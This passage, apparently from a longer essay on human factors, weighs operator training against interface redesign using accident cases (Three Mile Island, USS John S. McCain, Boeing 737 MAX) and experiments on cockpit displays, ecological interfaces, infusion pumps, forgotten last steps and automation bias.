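Investigators agreed on most of these facts but differed in emphasis. The Kemeny Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, and traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, the failure to learn from earlier incidents and the design of the control room. Time reported that the commission "put only small blame on the operators", which is right about fault but could mislead a reader about causes. Thomas Malone and colleagues, design specialists at the Essex Corporation, went further in NUREG/CR-1270, their human factors evaluation for the NRC. They attributed the errors to inadequate equipment design, presentation of information and emergency procedures rather than to deficiencies in the operators, but they too listed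 inadequate training as a cause.

The most direct repair was to the indicator. The NRC's action plan called for every licensed plant and licence applicant to show the position of its relief and safety valves in the control room. The NRC's regulations, listed in its *References and Guidance*, specify a "direct indication" of position, which rules out a light that shows only the command sent to the valve. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, evaluated one way to do this, using microphone-like sensors attached to the valve or its pipe. The sensors pick up the noise of steam flowing through the valve, which is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. The operator can then check the flow itself instead of relying on the command.

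In *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1989), the NRC reported that plants had also reviewed and modified their control rooms and added a display that gathers the most important safety readings. The regulations now also call for instruments that detect inadequate core cooling, which would have shown operators that their inference from the pressurizer was false.

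Changes to procedures fell between design and training. Before the accident, an operator generally had to identify what had gone wrong and then follow the procedure for that event. Afterwards, plants wrote emergency procedures around symptoms such as temperature and pressure, so that operators could protect the core before they had a diagnosis. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC had also told operators of similar reactors that they should generally leave emergency injection running until the coolant was at least 50 °F below its boiling point, a condition they could check without knowing the position of any valve.

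Training changed just as much. The NRC required plants to have access to a simulator and to teach operators to diagnose and recover from malfunctions. It raised the pass mark in its examinations, and a national body began accrediting training programmes. Loring Mills of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the accident, told Time that companies had been training people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly" but now confronted trainees with unexpected situations.

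The NRC credits the whole programme with significantly improving reactor safety. That may well be right, but the 1989 review mostly records what the NRC and the industry did, not how much each measure reduced errors. Plants received new displays, procedures and simulators in the same decade, so we cannot tell from their later record which of these helped most.

### USS *John S. McCain*, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the crowded Singapore Strait. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a figure of more than 83,700 passages through the strait by vessels of over 300 tons in 2016. The destroyer's captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and ordered a sailor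 at the neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles.

Soon afterwards the helmsman found that the ship no longer responded to the wheel and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but while moving control of the throttles on the touchscreens, the sailors had also moved the steering to the lee helm without realising it. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship straight, so when it returned to the centre, the destroyer began turning left towards the tanker.

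The captain's order to slow the ship was sensible, but its effect depended on whether the throttles for the two propellers were linked, and they weren't. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept its earlier speed for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn. The crew regained control from a third station, at the stern, about three minutes after the helmsman's report. By then it was too late to avoid the tanker. The collision at 5:24 a.m. killed ten sailors and injured 48.

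Several of the sailors handling the controls were on temporary assignment from the cruiser *Antietam*, whose steering system worked differently. The Navy's investigators found that these sailors had received too little training on the ship's system. The bridge team also did not follow its emergency procedure for loss of steering, which included warning nearby ships.

The NTSB's investigation summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It lists the steering mode as a contributing factor. The ship was in "backup manual" mode, in which one station could take over the steering from another without the other's agreement. The NTSB also found, in a passage quoted by Professional Mariner, that the design of the touchscreen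 controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

These findings are compatible, because a confusing control makes a mistake more likely, while training and procedures affect how often sailors make it and how quickly they recover. Other destroyers sailed with the same system and did not collide, which suggests that a prepared crew could usually operate it safely. But nobody knows how many of those crews also lost track of the steering in open water, where three minutes of confusion would have harmed no one.

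The screens showed which station had control, so the state was less hidden than the capture-start altitude in Degani and Heymann's autopilot, and the helmsman could have found it by looking in the right place. A sailor who had practised losing control to the next station would probably have looked there early, whereas one trained on another ship had less reason to suspect that steering could move between stations by itself. The training could therefore have been much better without any change to the screens, which helps explain why the NTSB included training in the probable cause.

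In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to mechanical controls on its destroyers, beginning in the summer of 2020. According to Riviera, a maritime news outlet, physical throttles would replace the touchscreen ones as a result of the NTSB's findings. The admiral in charge of the programme said that crews had asked for them in a survey. With a pair of levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel when one is further forward than the other.

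Returning to levers would have helped with the unequal propellers, but it would not by itself have stopped the steering from passing to another station, which started the trouble. The remedy for that was partly procedural. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stop using backup manual mode except in an emergency. It also asked the Navy to revise the training standards for helmsmen, write instructions for transferring steering and thrust, and apply an established design standard to its bridge controls. The return to levers was therefore a reasonable correction to the interface, but it was not a test of whether levers would have prevented the collision.

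### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the earlier 737, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make it handle more like the earlier aircraft. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. If the pilot countered the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel and the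 sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

The Lion Air aircraft was flying normally, but one angle sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose kept dropping and the trim wheel beside the pilots' knees kept turning, because MCAS was responding to the false sensor reading.

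The pilots had no way to recognise MCAS, because neither the manual nor their training described it. In 2016 Boeing had asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the manual, and the FAA agreed. The pilots' experience on earlier 737s could also mislead them. On those aircraft, pulling back on the column interrupts electrical nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but on the MAX Boeing had disabled this function while MCAS was operating. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, cites the crashes as an example of human-machine conflict and writes that MCAS prevented the pilots from pulling up manually. That is a little too simple, since the trim switches still worked and two cutoff switches could disconnect the stabiliser motor. But pulling back, the natural response, was no longer enough.

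The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with the trim switches, then handed the controls to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. Neither used the cutoff switches. Unlike at Three Mile Island, where the operators' intervention caused the harm, the automation caused the harm at Lion Air, and the crew did not find the intervention that would have stopped it.

The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight did find the remedy. They had the same false reading and repeated dives, and a third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit. They switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or the cutoff switches, so the next crew learned little from it. The lesson from Davis-Besse had also not reached the people who most needed it.

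Boeing had meant every MAX to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, and Lion Air had not. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning and the lack of information about MCAS among the contributing factors. The crew needed both, because the warning would have drawn attention to the sensors without showing a pilot who had never heard of MCAS that a bad sensor could drive the nose down.

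After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both described the symptoms and instructed pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with switching off the motor. Neither named MCAS, though Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. Boeing left the software unchanged while it worked on a revision.

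Instructing pilots was the fastest remedy available, but Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House of Representatives committee investigating the MAX, said the FAA had calculated in December 2018 that without a software change the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. He said the calculation assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond within ten seconds. Even a 1% failure rate could lead to many crashes, because a fleet of thousands of aircraft would meet the fault repeatedly over several decades.

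The second crash came four months later. Shortly after take-off, the Ethiopian aircraft's left angle sensor failed and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots recognised the problem well enough to switch off the stabiliser motor, as the directive required. But they had not first trimmed the nose back up far enough, and their engines were still at take-off thrust. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail stopped them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on and made two brief trim inputs, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

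The crew's last decisive act was to switch the motor back on. This looks like an unsafe intervention, though it is hard to say what better action remained. They could not bring the nose up with the motor off, and once it was on, a long press of the trim switch might have done so before MCAS started again. The bulletin mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before switching the motor off, but only in a note, not as a numbered step. So the crew had been told to switch the motor off but had not practiced relieving the forces first, which was necessary for that step to work.

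In September 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would promptly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing's engineers had tested the stabiliser movement in the simulator without the shaking column, conflicting speeds and other alerts that a failed angle sensor would also cause. None of the crews on the three flights with this fault reacted as Boeing had assumed. The House committee reported that Boeing's safety analysis allowed pilots about four seconds to respond, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

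The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots' responses with all the alerts a fault would produce, and that the FAA develop better tools for measuring those responses. It did not argue that designers should never rely on pilots. These pilots had learned what to do, because runaway stabiliser was a memorised procedure on the 737, but the surrounding alarms made it harder to recognise that the procedure applied.

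Boeing had a financial reason to limit pilot training on the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, and its managers treated avoiding that requirement as a goal of the programme. Pilots moving from the previous 737 took a computer course instead. When Lion Air itself asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training the MAX required. Low training costs helped Boeing sell the MAX, as did a system that made it fly like the old aircraft and that pilots did not have to learn about. The case is therefore not a fair test of either training or interface design, because the same commercial aim weakened both.

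The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months, and required changes to the aircraft and the training. The new software compares the two angle sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The sensor-disagreement warning now works on every MAX. Pilots have to train in a full simulator, including on how to handle a runaway stabiliser and turn the trim wheel by hand.

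The redesign prevents a single bad sensor from producing the repeated dives, even if the crew does nothing. Training alone could only have improved the crew's chance of recovering from them. But pilots still have to recognise a failed sensor among several misleading alerts, and to fly the aircraft when the stabiliser runs away for some other reason, so the simulator sessions also had a practical use.

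In December 2020 the US Congress went further and required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any safety-critical system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline. Congress exempted them in 2022, which kept the cockpits similar across the family so that pilots could go on moving between versions. In return, Boeing had to improve the interface by adding a better measure of the wing's angle to the airflow and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings, and eventually had to fit both to the MAXs already flying. In 2024 the FAA also tightened its general rules for assessing aircraft systems, particularly for faults that can go undetected until a second failure occurs.

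### How much an accident can prove

One accident is enough to refute the claim that trained operators will always cope. After the MAX crashes, Boeing could no longer argue that any competent crew would stop a runaway stabiliser in seconds. An accident is much weaker evidence of how often operators fail, because investigators seldom learn how many others faced the same problem and recovered.

The MAX is unusual because its record is nearly complete. Only three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation, and one of them landed safely. The first crew to need the emergency directive failed, which had only a 1% chance of happening if 99 crews in 100 could have followed it successfully. That 99% success rate therefore looks doubtful, but this is a single trial, and the true rate could have been 20% or 80%.

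For automation generally, accident records probably omit many successful interventions. In 2013 a working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots reported on how crews manage an aircraft's flight path, drawing on accidents, incident reports and thousands of flights with an observer in the cockpit. Its first finding was that pilots frequently reduce safety and operational risks and that the aviation system relies on their doing so. Crash records alone would make people seem mainly a source of trouble, and locking operators out on that evidence could prevent many more rescues than mistakes.

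Hindsight also makes the correct action look easier than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. The hot pipe at Three Mile Island may be an example. Its high temperature looks like a clear warning to anyone who knows that the valve was open, but the pipe had been hot for weeks and the operators were used to high readings. Hindsight can also make a design fix look more obvious than it was. People who know how the accident happened can easily pick out the one indicator that would have saved the plant and forget that the control room already had hundreds, many of which someone had once thought essential.

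When an accident has several causes, knowing what would have happened without one of them does not tell us what share of the accident to attribute to it. If the valve light had been accurate, the Three Mile Island operators would probably have closed the backup valve within minutes. Better instructions about emergency cooling would probably have let them save the core without finding the open valve. Since either change alone might have been enough, the accident cannot meaningfully be called 60% design and 40% training. A plant owner choosing between the two would need to know what each costs and how many other accidents each would prevent.

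Investigators of the same accident can disagree about what mattered most. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau examined the destroyer's collision with a tanker separately from the Americans in *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). It blamed a "series of missteps" by the destroyer's crew and insufficient action by the tanker's, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. In its own report, covered by gCaptain, the Navy called the collision preventable and found multiple failures. It also prosecuted the captain, who pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018. The NTSB gave the most weight to the Navy's oversight.

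The final Ethiopian report on flight 302, published in 2022, drew a sharper dispute. It concentrated on MCAS and on Boeing's failure to provide adequate information. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the repeated dives, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about how the crew handled the aircraft, including its speed. French investigators raised similar objections. Each side had a stake, since Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States had certified the aircraft. Both sides had the same second-by-second data from the flight recorders, but the data could not settle their disagreement over how much a manufacturer may reasonably expect of a trained crew.

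## What happened when experiments compared training with a better display?

Experimenters can use a simulator to roughly repeat an emergency with a better-trained crew or a clearer display, which accident investigators cannot do. The most direct comparison is a 1998 experiment by Feary and colleagues with pilots of the MD-11, a three-engined airliner with a highly automated cockpit. Pilots who had both extra training and a new display understood the automation better than pilots who had neither, but the experiment does not show how much each remedy contributed.

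### The MD-11 experiment

The MD-11's software can manage climb, cruise and descent by choosing a target altitude, a target speed and a way of reaching them. It makes these choices using 289 rules. The ordinary cockpit display describes how the automation is using the controls. For example, "PITCH" and "IDLE" together mean that the automation is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose, with the engines at idle. The same pair of words appears for more than three different behaviours.

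When a controller keeps the aircraft high beyond the point where it should have started down, the automation descends fast to get back to its planned path. If the planned path is too steep, the automation holds its speed steady until the path flattens out. The ordinary display reads "PITCH" and "IDLE" in both cases, and only the target speed differs. The new display names the behaviour, as "LATE DESCENT" or "DESCENT OVERSPEED". A pilot who sees "LATE DESCENT" has reason to suspect that the aircraft may miss its next altitude restriction.

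There was also room for training to help. In a survey before the experiment, only 23% of 203 MD-11 pilots at Federal Express thought they needed no further training in reading the mode display. According to *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001), airlines taught only the basic features of such systems and in effect relied on pilots to discover the rest and tell each other.

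Feary and colleagues randomly assigned 27 MD-11 pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group had no extra training and flew with the ordinary display. The night before, the training group took a laptop course that usually lasted one and a half to two hours and taught them to infer the aircraft's behaviour from the ordinary display. The display group took the same course, illustrated with the new display, and then flew with that display.

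Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. The experimenters stopped the simulator eight times and asked what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after a stated change, such as a clearance to climb. They also handed the pilot a device with sliding strips, on which the pilot set out what the mode display would show next. The average proportions of correct answers were:

| Task | Baseline | Training | Training and display |
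|---|---|---|---|
| Set out the next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describe the current situation | 74% | 80% | 92% |
| Describe the next situation | 61% | 77% | 83% |

The percentages for the two description tasks are calculated from the scores in the study's appendix because the main text contains two errors. It divides the scores for the current situation by eight stops, although pilots answered those questions at only seven. It also reports 79% for the baseline group on the next situation, but the appendix scores give 61%.

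According to the main text, the display group was significantly better than both other groups at setting out the next mode display. The appendix reports a significant difference only from the baseline group, which is the safer reading because the display group averaged 91% and the training group 86%, with nine pilots in each. The training group scored higher than the baseline group on all three tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence against the training, because with groups of nine, a true difference has to be about 1.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

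Taken at face value, the averages suggest that the two remedies helped with different questions. In describing the next situation, the training group scored 16 points above the baseline, which was most of the display group's 22-point gain. In describing the current situation, the training group scored only 6 points above the baseline, compared with 18 for the display group. This is plausible because the new display names what the aircraft is doing now, while pilots need to know a rule to predict how it will respond to a new clearance. At one stop in cruise, only one of the nine baseline pilots correctly predicted how the automation would control speed next, compared with six in the training group and eight in the display group.

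The form of the test favoured the display group. Pilots with the ordinary display chose two control-mode labels for the next mode display, while pilots with the new display chose a single plainer label, which the researchers counted twice. Scores on those labels account for about 70% of the display group's lead over the baseline group on that task. On speed and altitude, which all the pilots set the same way, the baseline group scored 91%, the training group 94% and the display group 98%. The written questions also used the new display's names for the aircraft's behaviour, so the display group could read off answers that the others had to work out.

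By chance, the baseline group's pilots had the most experience on the MD-11, an average of 1,672 hours, against 1,022 in the training group and 604 in the display group. The surveys of surprised pilots suggest that experience helps. If so, the results understate the benefits of both the display and the training, though the researchers draw this conclusion only for the display.

### The missing group

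No pilots flew with the new display and without the course. Feary and colleagues concluded that pilots need both, but only such a group could show that. A full "two-by-two" experiment would have four groups, with neither remedy, training only, the display only, and both. The researchers could then calculate whether each remedy makes the other more or less useful:

interaction = score with both − score with training only − score with display only + score with neither.

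For setting out the next mode display, the interaction is 91 − 86 − D + 79, or 84 − D, where D is the score that pilots with only the display would have achieved. If D were 79%, the display would not help untrained pilots, and the interaction would be +5 points. If D were 91%, training would add nothing for pilots who had the display, and the interaction would be −7 points. If D were 84%, the interaction would be zero and the two benefits would add up. The experiment is compatible with all three possibilities. An airline would want to know which was true before paying for both remedies.

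The researchers also measured understanding rather than intervention. They told pilots to keep the aircraft in its fully automatic mode for as long as possible, so nobody had to decide whether to take over. A pilot who knows what the aircraft will do next is presumably less likely to intervene wrongly, but understanding does not guarantee the right action, as the pilots with "inert" knowledge in Sarter and Woods's simulator show.

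Most of the pilots who used the new display liked it and wanted it in their own aircraft. A few missed the words "PITCH" and "THRUST", which the designers had removed. One pointed out that the tail can strike the ground when the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and was not sure whether the new display would help or hinder pilots' understanding of this. The designers replied that they could easily put the words back, but the objection was still a good one because changing a display to make one fact clearer can obscure another.

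Three years later, several of the same researchers focused more on redesign. Sherry and colleagues found that during descent and approach, one button could engage any of six flight paths, and the automation could switch between them by itself. A typical system selected its target altitude from 16 possibilities and its target speed from 26, most of which pilots rarely saw. The researchers proposed that each control should produce only one behaviour. This would reduce what pilots had to learn, so it would partly be a change to training.

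### Displays that show how a process works

The MD-11 display named behaviours the designers already knew about. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out to help operators with unforeseen events, which they considered the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They reasoned that operators learn to handle familiar events through training and experience, and that designers can write procedures for unfamiliar events they anticipate, but that neither helps much with events nobody foresaw.

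They proposed displaying the constraints that govern a process when it is working properly. These include its purpose, the balance of mass and energy, the functions of its parts, and how those parts connect. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see the constraints can notice the fault without having met it before. For example, if water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level should rise. A display that shows both flows beside the level lets the operator spot a leak because the level doesn't rise as it should, even if no manual describes that leak. A similar display of the coolant entering and leaving the reactor would probably have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

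Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the approach has limits. Designers can display only the constraints they understand, some quantities are hard to measure, and noisy sensors make a properly working process look slightly faulty.

Vicente tested the idea on DURESS, a computer simulation of a heating and water-supply process with two reservoirs. One display showed only component settings and the quantities the operator had to control. The other added higher-level information, such as the balances. Participants watched the process run normally, run with a fault, or behave in ways that broke the laws of physics, then had to recall its final state and diagnose what had happened. They had no formal training in running the system or diagnosing faults, no feedback, and only one session to get used to each display. Vicente and Rasmussen describe the results as preliminary support for their approach.

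The participants included both novices and people with theoretical knowledge of such processes, so the experiment crossed knowledge with display. But the experts had acquired their knowledge before the experiment, so comparing the two groups does not test training. People who have studied physics may differ from others in many other ways.

In a later experiment, people spent six months starting up, adjusting and shutting down a revised version of the simulation and dealing with routine and unusual faults. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner than people with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Months of practice had therefore not made up for the poorer display. Individuals also differed substantially, which makes the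 averages less reliable because such a long study can follow only a few people.

That experiment comes close to testing a display without training. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, point out that students in the six-month studies had no initial instruction and had to discover how the process worked. Some of them did not reflect on what the display showed and acquired only shallow knowledge. A short course might have helped them use the display better.

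Catherine Burns and colleagues came closer to real plant conditions in 2008 by testing ecological displays with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, rather than with students controlling a simulated water system. The displays improved the operators' awareness of the plant's state in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly in comparison with traditional displays. Vicente and Rasmussen's argument predicts a benefit in such scenarios, because operators have more need to work out what is wrong when they lack a good procedure. But better awareness does not guarantee the right intervention, and some graphical displays have not helped supervisors at all.

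### Using a display to teach

A display that makes the workings of a process visible might also teach the operator how the process works. *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* sets out this hypothesis for flying, suggesting that a novice could use the display to perform the task immediately, as a skill, while learning the underlying constraints.

Borst and colleagues tested the idea on 16 aerospace students who were new to air traffic control. The students had to keep simulated aircraft apart by giving them new headings. They all attended the same short lecture, which taught a standard solution for each of five kinds of conflict. For example, if two aircraft are on crossing paths, the controller should turn the slower one to pass behind the faster one.

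Eight of the students then practised with an ordinary radar display, and the other eight with a display that drew triangles around the selected aircraft. Each triangle marked the combinations of speed and heading that would bring the aircraft too close to another one. A line showed the aircraft's current speed and heading, and the student could resolve the conflict by moving the line out of every triangle. In a crossing conflict, the student could see why the standard solution worked, because there was much more free space on the side that took the slower aircraft behind the other one.

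At the end of the two-day experiment, both groups used the ordinary radar. Some scenarios included a third aircraft placed so that the standard solution would cause a new conflict. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they detected and resolved conflicts. However, the students' comments while they worked showed that those who had trained with the ecological display reasoned more laboriously and paid more attention to goals beyond resolving the immediate conflict.

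The experiment did not show a useful improvement in performance, but with eight students in each group, it cannot rule one out. Laborious reasoning may be a good sign in a student on the second day, but a controller separating a dozen aircraft needs to be quick. Borst and colleagues also warn that a student can use the display by rote, moving the line out of the triangle without asking why the triangle is there. Such a student may learn little and come to depend on the display.

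Changing the training instead of the display produced a similar pattern. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people on a control task, either by teaching procedures or by explaining how the system worked. The type of training had little effect on how well people controlled the system, but it considerably changed their strategies and the way they understood it. Seventeen of them returned eight months later without having practised, and the general decline the researchers expected did not occur. In both experiments, the remedy changed how people thought about the system without clearly improving how well they ran it, so a better understanding of a system is weak evidence that operators will handle it more safely.

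### Five years of practice against a new pump

One test measured a potentially fatal error in the use of hospital equipment. A patient-controlled analgesia pump delivers a painkiller, often morphine, when the patient presses a button. Before the patient can use it, a nurse has to enter the drug's concentration.

*Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (Vicente, 2000) described a hazard in one PCA pump, the Lifecare 4100. In two of the pump's three configurations, the screen initially showed a concentration of 0.1 milligrams per millilitre, which the nurse could accept or change. Common concentrations of morphine were 1 and 5 milligrams per millilitre. The pump calculates the volume to deliver by dividing the dose by the concentration, so at the initial setting it delivers 10 millilitres for a dose of 1 milligram. If the drug's actual concentration is 1 milligram per millilitre, the patient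 receives ten times the intended dose, and if it is 5, fifty times. Safety organisations had reported several deaths of patients using the pump.

Abbott, the manufacturer, wrote in 1997 that a well-educated clinical staff was one of the keys to using such pumps successfully. Vicente replied that education was necessary but not sufficient, because attentive and well-trained people still sometimes make mistakes. Abbott also maintained that requiring nurses to make an active decision about the concentration ensured that they looked at it. Vicente answered that pressing a button doesn't prove what a person has looked at or thought about. He was right, since people often click through terms and conditions without reading them.

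Another designer of human-machine interfaces disagreed with Vicente about the remedy. The designer made a letter public at Abbott's request, and the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation printed it in its newsletter (APSF, 2000). The designer accepted most of Vicente's premises about how people use machines, including that people will make errors and that design affects them, but called his explanation of the accidents and his proposed fix flawed. Experiments are better than letters for settling disagreements about what a particular design should be.

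Vicente had already run such experiments with his colleague Laura Lin and the anaesthesiologist John Doyle. They analysed how nurses programmed the Lifecare 4100 and designed a new interface, which needed at most 12 screens instead of 27. It showed users where they were in the sequence, labelled the steps more clearly and made errors easier to correct. Twelve student nurses tried computer versions of both interfaces and were faster and made fewer errors with the new one.

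A further test involved professional nurses who had used the existing pump for more than five years on average. They had only half an hour's experience with the new interface, yet it eliminated their errors in entering the drug concentration. Few experiments compare designs with such a large difference in users' experience. If experience were enough to prevent these errors, the nurses should have done better on the pump they knew.

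Practice is not the same as good training, though. A nurse who has rarely had an error pointed out may repeat it for years, and nobody in this experiment took a course specifically on the concentration screen. The researchers were also testing their own design. An error that never occurs in a small experiment may still occur in a hospital. If people program a pump n times without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a hundred perfect trials, the rate could still be 3%, which would be far too high for a pump that hospitals use every day.

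### Forgotten last steps

People often leave the original in a photocopier after collecting the copies. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error, because the forgotten step comes after the person has achieved their main goal. In one American railway accident, a crew finished its work on the track and went home without returning a switch to its normal position, so a freight train went down the wrong line.

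Michael Byrne and Elizabeth Davis compared several remedies for this error in 2006. In their laboratory task, participants operated a spacecraft's simulated weapon and had to remember a final step after destroying the target. Some were praised for good performance or told when they performed poorly, and some were retrained. Errors became less frequent with practice in every group, but none of these measures reduced them significantly more than practice alone. Byrne and Davis reordered the task for another group so that people had to perform the easily forgotten step before they could reach their goal, and that group never made the error.

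This zero is more convincing than the one for the pump because it follows from the design. Nobody can forget to do something afterwards if they have to do it first. Cash machines that return the card before they release the money use the same principle. People can still leave without the money, but they are much less likely to forget it because it is what they came for.

Training does little to prevent postcompletion errors, in which people forget the last step of a task after achieving their goal, because they tend to turn to the next goal. Even experts make these errors, and an interruption just before the last step makes them much more likely. People already know what to do, so they need a reminder when the step is due rather than more instruction.

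The timing and prominence of the reminder both matter. In an early experiment, a cue that stayed on the screen throughout the task made no significant difference. Phillip Chung and Byrne later found that a plain indicator did little, while a conspicuous cue that appeared just as the last step came due worked much better. Similarly, pilots often miss the green boxes that announce mode changes in airliners. Adding a small light to a crowded panel may therefore not change what operators notice.

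Where redesigning the machine costs too much, a new procedure can prevent some of the errors. Railway conductors have to tell the yardmaster how they have left the track switches, but sometimes forget after moving their wagons. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied this with 28 undergraduates in a train-yard simulator. In one condition, the students received all their jobs at the start. In the other, they received one job at a time and had to call the yardmaster for the next, which reminded them to make the report. Giving out jobs one at a time reduced the error by 65% on average. The researchers had trained the students for two days and checked that each had made the report at least once, so the remaining errors were unlikely to come from ignorance. Experienced conductors might forget less often than students, and so benefit less from the procedure.

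The contrast with the MD-11 study helps explain why training can appear to work in one experiment but not in another. Many of the baseline pilots, who took no course, could not say what the automation would do next. The averages suggest that the two-hour course taught pilots in the other groups some of the rules that determined this. The people who forgot the last step, however, already knew the rule. It therefore makes sense to ask operators to explain the correct action before deciding whether to teach it to them again.

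None of these experiments randomly assigned people to all four combinations of training and design. Byrne and Davis came close, but no group in their study received both retraining and redesign. Testing that group would have been uninformative in their task, because redesign alone eliminated the errors. The missing groups would be worth testing for the MD-11 display or an ecological display in a control room, because operators still have a lot to understand when they use those displays.

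## Can training stop operators from relying too much on automation?

Operators who rely too much on automation often know it can fail but don't act on that knowledge, so warning them again does little. Practising with automation that actually fails helps more, but mainly against the kind of failure they practised with.

A driver using satellite navigation can make both errors that researchers study. A driver who follows an instruction to turn right, past a no-entry sign and into a one-way street, makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. If the system fails to announce a lower speed limit and the driver doesn't notice the sign, that is an omission error. Automation bias, which means following an automated aid without adequate checking, covers both errors. Complacency is the lack of checking itself, which here means looking at road signs less than the system's reliability and the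 stakes warrant.

Over-reliance on automation leads to both wrong and missed interventions because the operator depends on it to detect problems and choose responses. In a control room, a false diagnosis can lead an operator to make an unsafe intervention, such as shutting down a healthy pump. If the alarm fails to sound, the same operator may do nothing while a real fault gets worse.

Skipping a check is not always complacent. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L the loss from acting on wrong advice. A check is worth making if p × d × L is greater than its cost. If the advice is wrong once in 100 times, a check reveals 90% of errors, and a wrong repair costs 1,000 times as much as a check, then each check saves, on average, nine times its cost. If the operator is inattentive and catches only 10% of errors, the check breaks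 even.

### The claim that training cannot prevent it

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both problems and concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also finds that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for an operator's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Operators in that position give more attention to the manual tasks. This is usually sensible, which may be why warnings do so little to change it.

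Part of the evidence came from experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a project for NASA, describes one with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

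Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Yet the aid improved overall performance, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. Always obeying the aid would have produced 88 correct responses, so the students' supervision added almost nothing.

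On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94%. Lowering their opinion of it further might therefore not have made them check more.

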